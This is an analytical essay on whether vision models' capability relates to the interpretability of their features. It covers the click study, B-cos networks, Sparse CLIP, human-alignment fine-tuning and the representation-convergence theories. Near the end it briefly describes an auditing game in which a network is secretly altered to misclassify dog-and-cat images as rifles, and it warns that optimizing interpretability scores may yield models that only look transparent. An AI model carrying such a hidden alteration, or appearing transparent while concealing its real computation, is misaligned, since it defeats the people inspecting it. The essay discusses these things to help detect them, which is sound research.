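The THINGS result is less secure than its p-values suggest. Colin, Oliver and Serre list each model's scores in their short paper on similarity and interpretability, which uses the same click data as the six-model study. Recalculating from these scores confirms that 0.84 is a Pearson coefficient mislabeled as Spearman's. Spearman's coefficient is 0.77, with an exact p-value of about 0.10. The main result on capability has the same error. Spearman's correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is about −0.75, not −0.48, but it is still not significant.

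Six models are also too few to separate this property from locality. By the formula for three correlations, locality and the THINGS score must correlate with each other at roughly 0.75 to 0.9. Either could correlate with interpretability only because it correlates with the other, or both could reflect supervised training.

### Opposite scores for similar models

More seriously, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues obtained very different scores on the same kind of test. Four of the models in their study correspond to ones in the six-model study.

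| Model | Localizability | THINGS (Colin, Oliver and Serre) | THINGS (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues) | Levels, coarse-grained (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5% | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6% | 34.9% | 36.1% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9% | 51.2% | 57.4% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8% | 43.2% | 46.9% |

Across these four models, localizability correlates at 0.99 with the THINGS scores of Colin, Oliver and Serre, and at −0.89 with each set of scores from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues. In their data, the supervised ViT-B performs close to chance and DINOv2 performs best of the pretrained models they compared.

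Part of the difference may come from the supervised models. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, while Colin and colleagues took theirs from timm, where some versions have broader pretraining. That can't explain the difference for DINOv2, whose weights both groups took from Meta. Its THINGS score differs by more than 9 points, almost as much as the whole range across the six models. This is probably because the two groups took different vectors from the network. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used the class token from DINOv2's penultimate layer, and another layer or an average over the patches could give quite different similarities.

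Odd-one-out scores are sensitive to such choices because they depend on how strongly each feature counts as well as on which features a model has. In the lizard example, multiplying the "animal" number by 6 gives $(6, 3)$ for the lizard, $(0, 3)$ for the leaf and $(6, 0)$ for the cat. The lizard's similarity is now 0.89 to the cat and 0.45 to the leaf. The leaf therefore becomes the odd one out, even though the model has the same two features and they respond to the same things.

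This also happens with real models. SigLIP's THINGS score rose from 43.2% to 61.5% when Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues applied a learned linear transformation to its vectors, without changing the network. A sparse autoencoder trained on the transformed vectors might find somewhat different features, because its squared error gives more weight to larger numbers. But a model with a low score may still have features that people would recognize.

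The correlation between coarse-grained similarity and interpretability therefore needs to be checked with both measured on the same vectors. Colin and colleagues could compute THINGS scores from the patch tokens on which they trained the autoencoders, then test whether the correlation holds for other layers and for the class token.

### Do larger or more accurate models agree more with people?

Interpretability might still improve with capability if agreement with people did make features easier to understand, and if larger or more accurate models agreed with people more. Evidence from odd-one-out judgments is mostly against the second condition. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared a wide range of supervised, self-supervised and image-text models, and found a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and the THINGS score. Networks of different designs had similar THINGS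 scores when trained with the same objective, even though their accuracies differed considerably. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives had quite different scores.

Models trained on captions, or on datasets larger and more varied than ImageNet, matched human judgments better. Among the image-text models, however, the more accurate ones scored lower on THINGS.

The later study found no benefit from size either. Its supervised transformers scored 39.3%, 34.9% and 34.8% on THINGS, from smallest to largest. On Levels, two of Google's general-purpose language models that also accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better pretrained vision models. In the six-model study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the THINGS score was −0.71, which is not significant.

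Size does seem to matter in other tasks. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 representations predict the choices people make while learning a task from images. Large models did better, and so did representations that vary along fewer directions. The results resembled those from two of four similarity datasets. But representations that predicted people's choices well tended to do badly on ClickMe, which measures whether a model relies on the same parts of an image as people do. A larger model can therefore predict people's choices better while relying less on the parts of an image that people use.

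## Can training make a model both capable and interpretable?

Some changes to training make a model more interpretable by automatic measures, with little or no loss of accuracy. When researchers measured interpretability with people, they found that one change to training improved it greatly but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 7 points. Similar training improves counting and image retrieval, so whether a model becomes less capable, and by how much, depends on the task as well as on the measure of interpretability.

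### Why a correlation across models doesn't measure a cost

Suppose that a model's accuracy $a$ and interpretability $i$ both rise with the general quality of its training, $q$, and that a design choice $t$ trades one for the other:

$$a = q - t, \qquad i = q + t.$$

Changing $t$ in any of these models costs one point of accuracy for every point of interpretability. If $q$ and $t$ vary independently from model to model, the covariance of the two scores is

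$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, i) = \mathrm{Var}(q) - \mathrm{Var}(t),$$

which is zero when $q$ and $t$ vary equally. A comparison of existing models would then find no correlation, however many models it included. The opposite can happen too. If the developers of the most accurate models all happen to use a type of layer whose units are hard to predict, the correlation is negative even if switching to another type would cost nothing.

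To measure whether making a model more interpretable lowers its accuracy, researchers have to change one thing about how the model is built or trained, keep the rest the same, and measure both interpretability and accuracy. The result applies only to that change. A better method might avoid any loss of accuracy, and the loss isn't inevitable if accuracy holds up as the model becomes more interpretable.

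### Pushing units towards a single class

An early experiment of this kind studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers one category over the others. Researchers had often studied it by removing units from trained networks and measuring how much accuracy fell. That shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it needed to learn selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the training instead.

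Let $\mu_{\max}$ be a unit's average activation on the category it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. The selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A unit whose activation averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.3 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average index from the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalizes it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

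A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before the gain disappeared. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was only about 25%. In two other networks, trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity didn't improve accuracy but did little harm. One of them lost about 2 points when its selectivity was cut by a factor of 20.

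Training might have only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell too, so training had reduced selectivity and not just moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Near the output, category information apparently remained in combinations of units even when single units lost it. Colin and colleagues took the features for their six-model study from this end of the network.

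Class selectivity is also a poor measure of interpretability. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories are animals. A unit that responds equally to the eyes of all six and to nothing else has $\mu_{\text{rest}} = 5/9$ and an index of only 0.29, although people could easily name it. Rewarding selectivity discourages such shared features, which may be why accuracy fell so sharply. The experiment therefore shows that forcing units to specialize in one category lowers accuracy, but not that making units understandable does. Later comparisons of whole models, such as the nine-model study by Zimmermann and colleagues, tested people's predictions instead.

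### B-cos networks

Another approach is to change the network's design so that it can account for its own decisions. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the ordinary linear step, in which a unit computes the dot product of its weights $w$ and its input $x$. If $w$ has length one, the B-cos version is

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; w^\top x.$$

With $B = 1$ this is the ordinary step. With $B = 2$, an input of length one at 60 degrees to the weights gives 0.25 instead of the ordinary 0.5, while one in the same direction as the weights still gives 1. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights closely match the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

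For any particular image, the extra factor is just a number. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the image, and the matrices for all layers combine into one:

$$y = W(x)\,x.$$

The score for a category is therefore an exact sum of pixel contributions, whereas a RISE heatmap is only an estimate. The hospital from the first section could see how much of a "lesion" score came from the technician's measuring mark.

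The B-cos version of VGG-11 was more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network, while the other B-cos networks lost a little accuracy, in one case 1.1 points. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of a B-cos ResNet-152 rose from 77.0% to 80.2% with more data augmentation and 600 passes through the data instead of 90. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted networks that had already been trained. They converted a CLIP model with limited data and computing power, and report that its accuracy stayed competitive on a variety of datasets without training on those datasets' categories.

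The interpretability measure here is how well an explanation locates the evidence for a category. Researchers arrange photographs of different categories in a grid and check how much of the explanation for one category falls on the right photograph. No standard explanation method scored higher on conventional networks than the B-cos networks' own explanations. But this tests explanations of decisions, and a person can know which pixels raised the "dog" score without knowing what any feature inside the network represents. If the explanation highlights a dog's head, the network could have separate features for ears, fur and snouts, or a single feature that also responds to teddy bears. The click task could test whether B-cos networks also have more understandable features.

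### Sparsity built into CLIP

People usually get sparse features from CLIP by training a sparse autoencoder on the finished model, but the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction lowers accuracy somewhat. With one published autoencoder for CLIP's ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy drops from 68.8% to 67.5%. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained CLIP from scratch with two changes to its output layer. They set negative outputs to zero and made the output 72 times as wide, which gives 55,296 numbers per image instead of 768.

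Contrastive training then produces sparsity without a separate penalty. CLIP learns to give an image and an unrelated caption dissimilar vectors. In ordinary CLIP, these vectors can share active units, as with $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose dot product is zero. Without negative numbers, every term in the sum $\sum_i u_i v_i$ is zero or positive, so the sum is zero only if no unit is active in both vectors. Training therefore has to activate different units for unrelated inputs. This takes many units, and in small-scale tests, removing negative numbers without widening the output reduced accuracy. Removing negative numbers also makes individual units more meaningful, because most rotations of the representation would bring them back.

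Methods that imposed sparsity more directly worked less well. Qin and colleagues tried a TopK rule and a penalty on large activations. Both made the representation very sparse from the start of training, and accuracy was much lower. When they only removed negative numbers, sparsity developed gradually.

They then trained large models (ViT-L/14) on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Sparse+ is sparser than Sparse because the two differ in a setting that limits how sharply the model can separate matching from non-matching pairs. All scores are percentages.

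| | Dense CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units active per image | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Naming the object in a marked box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, which is about right for classification. The Sparse model's higher average depends on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them, where it gains 4.1 points. It loses about 0.2 points on average over the other five tests. But matching images with captions gets worse, by up to 5.7 points in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while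 the captions in this test usually mention several things.

The evidence that the features are more interpretable is weaker. Qin and colleagues used Dreyer and colleagues' clarity score, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet, Sparse+ scored 0.559 and the ViT-B/32 autoencoder 0.519, compared with a baseline of 0.485 for the whole image collection. Qin and colleagues didn't report a score for dense CLIP, so the clarity figures, unlike the accuracy figures, don't compare the model before and after the change. The autoencoder also came from a smaller model.

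Clarity also favours narrow features. A feature for spaniels will score higher than one for animals, though both are easy to understand. Judging by the published sparsity figures, the average active feature responds to a several times larger share of images in the autoencoder than in Sparse+, which could explain much of the difference in clarity. A similar score hardly changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones.

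The examples provide some more direct evidence. Because images and texts share the same units, Qin and colleagues could look up which of 98,619 words activate each unit most strongly. The words usually fitted the images. One unit responds to British currency, buildings and food, and to the names of British cities. But Qin and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict the units' responses. The sparsity also applies only to the output, so the layers before it may be no easier to understand than those in ordinary CLIP. The wider output gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues say they can't tell whether the performance gains come from the extra parameters or the sparsity.

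### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on human judgments

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, used tests with people to compare DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a set of human judgments about fine visual similarity. Each item in NIGHTS has a reference image and two variations on it, which differ in things like pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People choose the variation that looks more like the reference.

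Fine-tuning makes the model's distances agree with these choices. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, give the loss for models trained this way. If $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, $x$ the reference, $x^+$ the variation people chose and $x^-$ the other one, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - [d(x, x^-) - d(x, x^+)]\big).$$

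Suppose the chosen image is at a distance of 0.28 and the other at 0.30. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training continues to widen the gap until it reaches 0.05.

Colin, Oliver and Serre ran the click task from the six-model study on features from a new sparse autoencoder for each model, and analysed the answers of 119 people.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS | Localizability |
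|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

The fine-tuned model scored significantly higher on localizability than DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose scores did not differ significantly in this experiment. Its features were active in smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the scene, and the synthetic images that activated them most looked plainer. Colin and colleagues suggest that these differences also explain why accuracy fell. A feature that combines a boat with the water around it helps to recognize boats, but it is harder to point to than a feature for the hull alone.

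The human judgments may not have caused the gain. Any fine-tuning on these images might have made the features more local, and a model fine-tuned on the same images with random answers would help test this. The study also covers only one family of models. It included no task in which people described the features, and plainer features could be easier to find without being easier to name.

This experiment also shows that a correlation across models can be misleading. Colin and colleagues found that higher agreement with NIGHTS didn't come with higher localizability across the six models, yet training on these judgments raised localizability by more than 15 points. The six models were less than 5 points apart on NIGHTS, so comparing them couldn't show what would happen at 95.5%. Adding the fine-tuned model as a seventh changes the correlation from −0.41 to about +0.37, though neither is significant.

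### Losses on categories, gains on objects

Judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, this fine-tuning seems to make a model considerably less capable. Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned several models on NIGHTS and tested them on a wider range of tasks. The table shows some of their results for DINOv2.

| Task | Measure | DINOv2 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (FSC147) | average error, lower is better | 57.5 | 44.9 |
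| Finding the same item of clothing (DeepFashion2) | correct first result | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Segmentation (DAVIS) | mIoU | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | mIoU | 44.1 | 41.8 |

Counting improved in 35 of 36 comparisons across six models. Classification of natural photographs got worse, consistent with the drop on ImageNet. Segmentation improved on all five datasets for the original DINO, but for DINOv2 the mIoU fell on three of the five. Those three helped guide the selection of DINOv2's training images, so fine-tuning may have undone some of that advantage. For segmentation, Sundaram and colleagues trained the patch tokens along with the class token, so the models that segmented better may differ from the one in the click task.

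Sparse CLIP similarly got better at naming the object in a box and worse at matching captions that describe a whole scene. In both cases, the researchers attribute the pattern to the changed model making less use of an object's surroundings. If they are right, a hospital might be able to use a more interpretable model to count cells without losing accuracy, but might lose accuracy if it used one to judge a whole scan.

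On ImageNet, fine-tuning DINOv2 didn't produce a better combination of accuracy and interpretability than the supervised ViT-B in the six-model study. ViT-B has a localizability of 86.0 and, according to Colin and colleagues' short paper on similarity, an accuracy of 78.9%. The fine-tuned DINOv2 is about 2 points less accurate and almost equally interpretable. Any advantage over ViT-B would have to come from tasks such as counting, and comparing the two models directly on those tasks would show whether there is one.

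The choice of human judgments used for training also matters. Coarse-grained agreement correlated with interpretability in the six-model study, so Colin and colleagues suggest training on odd-one-out judgments like those in THINGS. When Sundaram and colleagues trained on such judgments, performance on counting and retrieval got worse overall. A gentler method called gLocal, described in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), may avoid this. It applies a linear transformation that brings the overall arrangement of images closer to human judgments while preserving the similarities between close neighbours, and it keeps performance on other tasks the same or slightly improves it. However, Colin, Oliver and Serre point out that such work has typically treated better predictions of similarity judgments as a sign of interpretability without testing whether people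 understand the features.

Training features to be local might reduce accuracy even less. DINOv3 is both accurate and comparatively interpretable, and Gram anchoring improved segmentation in the large version of the model with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy. Running the click task on that version with and without Gram anchoring would show whether it also makes the features easier for people to locate.

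## What would follow if capability and interpretability were unrelated?

If capability and interpretability were unrelated, nobody could tell from a benchmark score how understandable a model's features are. Developers who wanted understandable features would have to measure interpretability and train for it. Several theories predict a link, and its absence would count against some of them more than others.

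"Unrelated" can mean uncorrelated or independent. Two scores are uncorrelated if the best-fitting straight line through a plot of one against the other is flat. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Independent scores are always uncorrelated, but the reverse isn't always true.

### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gives his own reading of how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought interpretability might change as models get stronger. On this account, very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Interpretability then rises as models become able to express the real concepts, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that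 it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien to people.

Suppose five models lie on the curve around its peak:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 70 |

The numerator of Pearson's formula is $-2 \cdot 70 - 1 \cdot 80 + 0 \cdot 90 + 1 \cdot 80 + 2 \cdot 70 = 0$, so the correlation is zero. Spearman's is zero too, yet a model's capability determines its interpretability exactly. Independence would therefore refute the curve, but a zero correlation wouldn't. Without model A, Pearson's $r$ drops to −0.63.

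One example Olah gave was that InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is more interpretable than AlexNet. No newer network beat GoogLeNet in the nine-model study, and it had the highest automated score of the 835 models. If interpretability peaks near GoogLeNet, comparisons of newer models should find a negative correlation between capability and interpretability. The 835-model comparison did, but the nine-model study found no trend when people saw photographs as examples.

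The dip before the peak, which Hubinger's readers call the "valley of confused abstractions", has less evidence. In a comment on the online discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah asks people not to take the graph, which he made for a talk in about 2017, too seriously. He does think some models get harder to understand and then easier. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, but models get easier again from larger convolutional networks to AlexNet and then InceptionV1. These are informal observations, and he gives several possible explanations besides confused concepts. Weak models may overfit their training data, stronger ones may have less superposition, or the pattern may be specific to vision.

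The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the valley exists in language models, because transformers with one layer are easier to interpret than large ones. One reply in the same discussion is that the curve might describe the amount of a model's ability that people can understand, rather than the share. If people understand 90% of a small model that does 10 things and 30% of a large one that does 100, the amount rises from 9 things to 30 even though the share falls. The human studies of vision models can't test for a valley, because they include no model simpler than GoogLeNet.

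### Less superposition in larger models

Olah's superposition explanation makes a narrower prediction. If larger models have less superposition, their units should be easier for people to predict, but their sparse autoencoder features might be no easier, because the features themselves need not change.

If capability were truly unrelated to the interpretability of autoencoder features, the kind that Colin and colleagues tested, that would not count against this theory. Finding no relationship for units would be a problem only if larger models have less superposition, and they may not. Superposition depends on the number of features per unit. Suppose one model stores 5,000 features in 1,000 units, and a better one stores 20,000 in 2,000. The better model is twice as wide but has 10 features per unit instead of 5. In the 835-model comparison, wider layers had more predictable units even though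 more accurate models had less predictable ones, which would fit this account.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a widespread hope, rarely stated outright, that good representations emerge on their own as developers add data and computing power. Huh, Cheung and colleagues go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and argue that capable models are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. They give three reasons: the more tasks a model must solve, the fewer representations work for all of them; larger models are more likely to find the best representation; and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

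To test this on vision, Huh and colleagues compared which photographs each of 78 models places closest together. Models that did well on a broad set of tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did.

This predicts that capable models differ less from each other in interpretability, which a correlation doesn't measure. Suppose three weak models score 60, 75 and 90, and three strong ones score 74, 75 and 76. Both groups have the same average, so the correlation with capability is zero, even though the strong models' scores are much closer together.

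The prediction follows most clearly if models agree completely. Huh and colleagues describe a representation by the dot products between its vectors for every pair of images. If two models of the same width have identical dot products, one representation is a rotation of the other. Their individual units may differ, but a sparse autoencoder would find the same features in both, apart from chance differences in training. People would find both sets of features equally easy to understand.

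Today's models are far from this, and even equally accurate foundation models differ in localizability. When Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on captioned images, agreement reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. They leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

To predict that capable models are *more* interpretable, one has to add that the shared representation is close to people's own. Huh and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They arranged colours by how often they occur together, first in images and then in text, and both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colour. But the same theory also gives a reason for doubt. Under idealized assumptions, they show that a model trained to recognize which observations occur together ends up with

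$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

If boats appear in 2% of scenes but in 20% of scenes with water, the logarithm of the ratio is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so the model represents boats and water as similar. This could produce features that mix a boat with its surroundings, which Colin and colleagues suspect are harder for people to locate. If capability and interpretability were truly unrelated, that would contradict the added assumption but leave the question of convergence open.

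Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question how far the convergence goes. They show that some common measures of similarity rise with a model's width even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep models because they have more layers to try. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled pairings exceed. With a maximum possible score of 1, the calibrated score is

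$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

An observed similarity of 0.5 with $\tau = 0.4$ becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a global measure, which uses the similarities between all the images, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close together but not on the distances between them, and they see this as refining the original hypothesis.

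The global version may still hold. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the calibration to the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the global trend kept its sign.

The difference between the two versions matters a lot for interpretability, because models that agree only on neighbours can have different features, and some can be harder to understand than others. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 30, but an autoencoder that minimizes squared error would treat the third point very differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that agreement between models doesn't establish what their representations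 are about.

### Is opacity the price of accuracy?

The opposite expectation is that more accurate models are harder to understand because they use more complicated patterns. Zimmermann and colleagues lean toward this view when they describe modern vision models as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", and Colin and colleagues do too when they speculate about "superhuman" features.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. She adds that people who understand a model can find errors in its data and make it more accurate. Her argument about simple models is weaker for photographs, because pixels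 aren't meaningful variables. However, she also describes image classifiers that explain a decision by comparing parts of the image with learned examples.

If capability and interpretability were truly unrelated among vision models, that would count against the general claim that better models are more opaque. It wouldn't prove Rudin right, because comparing existing models doesn't measure how much capability a model would lose if it were made more interpretable. The result would also cover only neural networks, so a deep network could still be much harder to understand than a linear regression.

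### What makes interpretability a separate dimension?

Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as an independent dimension of representation quality. A lack of correlation with capability can't establish this alone, since random interpretability scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

Psychologists have a standard approach to the problem, set out by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959. Different tests of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, an anxiety questionnaire should match a clinician's rating of anxiety better than it matches a vocabulary questionnaire.

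The six-model study uses three measures. Localizability is based on clicks, plausibility on how well descriptions fit the images, and agreement on how similar different people's descriptions are. To calculate agreement, a language model called MPNet turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between vectors. The middle column of the table shows the correlations that Colin and colleagues report, and the right-hand column shows the same correlations recalculated from their published scores for only the four foundation models.

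| Pair of measures | All six models | Four foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Localizability and plausibility | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Localizability and agreement | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Plausibility and agreement | 0.80 | −0.04 |

Six models are too few to establish convergent validity, even though the middle column looks like good evidence for it. The correlation of 0.80 between plausibility and agreement, which use the same written descriptions, comes from the supervised models scoring high on both. The two measures are unrelated among the four foundation models, though four models are too few to show that the measures really diverge. All three measures also depend on the same explanation panels.

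Confidence is a poor predictor of both plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues report correlations of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Across the six models' published scores, the rank correlations are lower, at about 0.26 and −0.20.

Discriminant validity is harder to claim. The three interpretability measures have an average absolute correlation of 0.52 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.67 with segmentation and 0.11 with grouping. Negative signs don't make the measures more distinct from capability, because if the correlation were strongly negative, one could still predict interpretability from a benchmark by reversing the ranking. Only grouping looks clearly separate. The correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility is almost as strong as the correlations among the interpretability measures.

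The tests might also be measuring little more than how concentrated a feature is. Locality correlates with plausibility at 0.99, more closely than localizability or agreement does. This high correlation is no objection if locality causes features to be understandable, as it may. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need features that are local but hard to understand, and others that are spread out but easy to understand, such as one for stormy skies.

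Measures based on labelled concepts and measures based on human predictions don't clearly agree. Among the four convolutional networks that Bau and colleagues compared, ResNet had the most concept detectors and GoogLeNet came third, but people predict GoogLeNet's units at least as well as ResNet-50's. Some concept scores may also largely measure the same category information as ImageNet accuracy, which would make them poor at separating interpretability from capability.

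Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection equates matching a list of concepts with being interpretable. The objection is reasonable if interpretability means that people can predict a feature. Concept scores are still useful, since someone might want to know whether a model has a unit for "lesion", but they need a different name from scores that measure how well people can predict features. Researchers could check how far the scores diverge by giving the same few dozen models a concept score, a click score and a description score, and comparing all three with several benchmarks.

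### What a null would support

A null would be a good reason to publish interpretability scores beside benchmark scores. If interpretability has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models and a correlation of $r$ with capability, someone who predicts it from capability with a straight line is left with an uncertainty of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

Localizability has a standard deviation of about 6 points in the six-model study. If its correlation with a benchmark score were $r = 0.95$, knowing the score would reduce that uncertainty to 1.9 points, and few people would pay for a human study. The uncertainty would stay at 6 points with $r = 0$ and fall only to 5.2 with $r = -0.5$, which is roughly what the 835-model comparison found. The case for measuring interpretability separately therefore holds for any weak or moderate correlation, which makes it much safer than the claim that capability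 and interpretability are unrelated.

Anyone publishing an interpretability score would have to report the test, the layer, the type of autoencoder and the images used, because each of these can change the ranking of models.

The second use is to choose between equally capable models. If such models differ in localizability with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of four will on average be about 6 points above their mean. For instance, a hospital that wants a model for ultrasound images might see no reason in ImageNet accuracy to prefer DINOv2 or SigLIP to CLIP, and could choose CLIP for its higher localizability. But the models have to be equally capable on the hospital's own task, which equal accuracy on ImageNet doesn't guarantee. The hospital would also want to repeat the interpretability test on ultrasound images, since the features that matter there may not be the ones that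 matter on ImageNet.

Finding no relationship would suggest that developers who want interpretable features have to train for them. Zimmermann and colleagues draw this conclusion from their nine models, and they hope automated scores will let developers optimize interpretability directly.

Optimizing a score may produce a model that only looks transparent, a risk that Hubinger reports from Olah and his coauthors. For example, colour detectors seem to do well on the automated forced-choice score even in an untrained network, so a developer who rewarded that score might get more colour detectors and no better understanding of how the model recognizes anything. A sensible precaution is to train on one measure and test on another, such as rewarding features for being local and then checking whether people describe them better.

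### What a null would not support

A null wouldn't make interpretability free. Models can show no correlation overall while every change that makes one of them more interpretable costs accuracy.

If capability and interpretability were unrelated, an interpretable model could still be unsafe. Colin and colleagues warn that a model with understandable features may still fail on unfamiliar data. Suppose the hospital's model has a feature for the measuring marks that technicians leave on ultrasound images, and uses it to detect lesions. People could easily locate and name this feature, so it would raise the model's interpretability score, but the model would still fail on an image without marks.

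Interpretability could let developers inspect a model before release and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Hubinger lists this as the most important benefit that Olah saw. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change by studying the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Success in this game would be more direct evidence of usefulness than a high click score, because a model could do well on clicks if most of its features are clear, even when the altered feature is among the few that aren't.

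A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes. Take a linear layer that scores category $c$ from a vector $x$, and an autoencoder that rebuilds $x$ as $\hat{x}$. The category's score splits into

$$w_c \cdot x = \underbrace{\sum_i z_i\,(w_c \cdot d_i)}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{w_c \cdot b_{\text{pre}}}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{w_c \cdot (x - \hat{x})}_{\text{what the autoencoder missed}}$$

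plus the layer's own constant. People see only features from the first part. Suppose features and constants together give "mud turtle" 4.0 and "box turtle" 3.8, but the missed part adds −0.5 to the first and 0.3 to the second. The model answers "box turtle", by 4.1 to 3.5, although the features favour "mud turtle". Someone who understood every feature perfectly would give a clear and wrong account of the decision.

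This matters for the six-model comparison because the two supervised models, which scored highest on interpretability, also have the autoencoders that leave out the most. Researchers could separately measure how much the missing part affects the models' answers by replacing each vector with its reconstruction and counting how often the predicted category changes.
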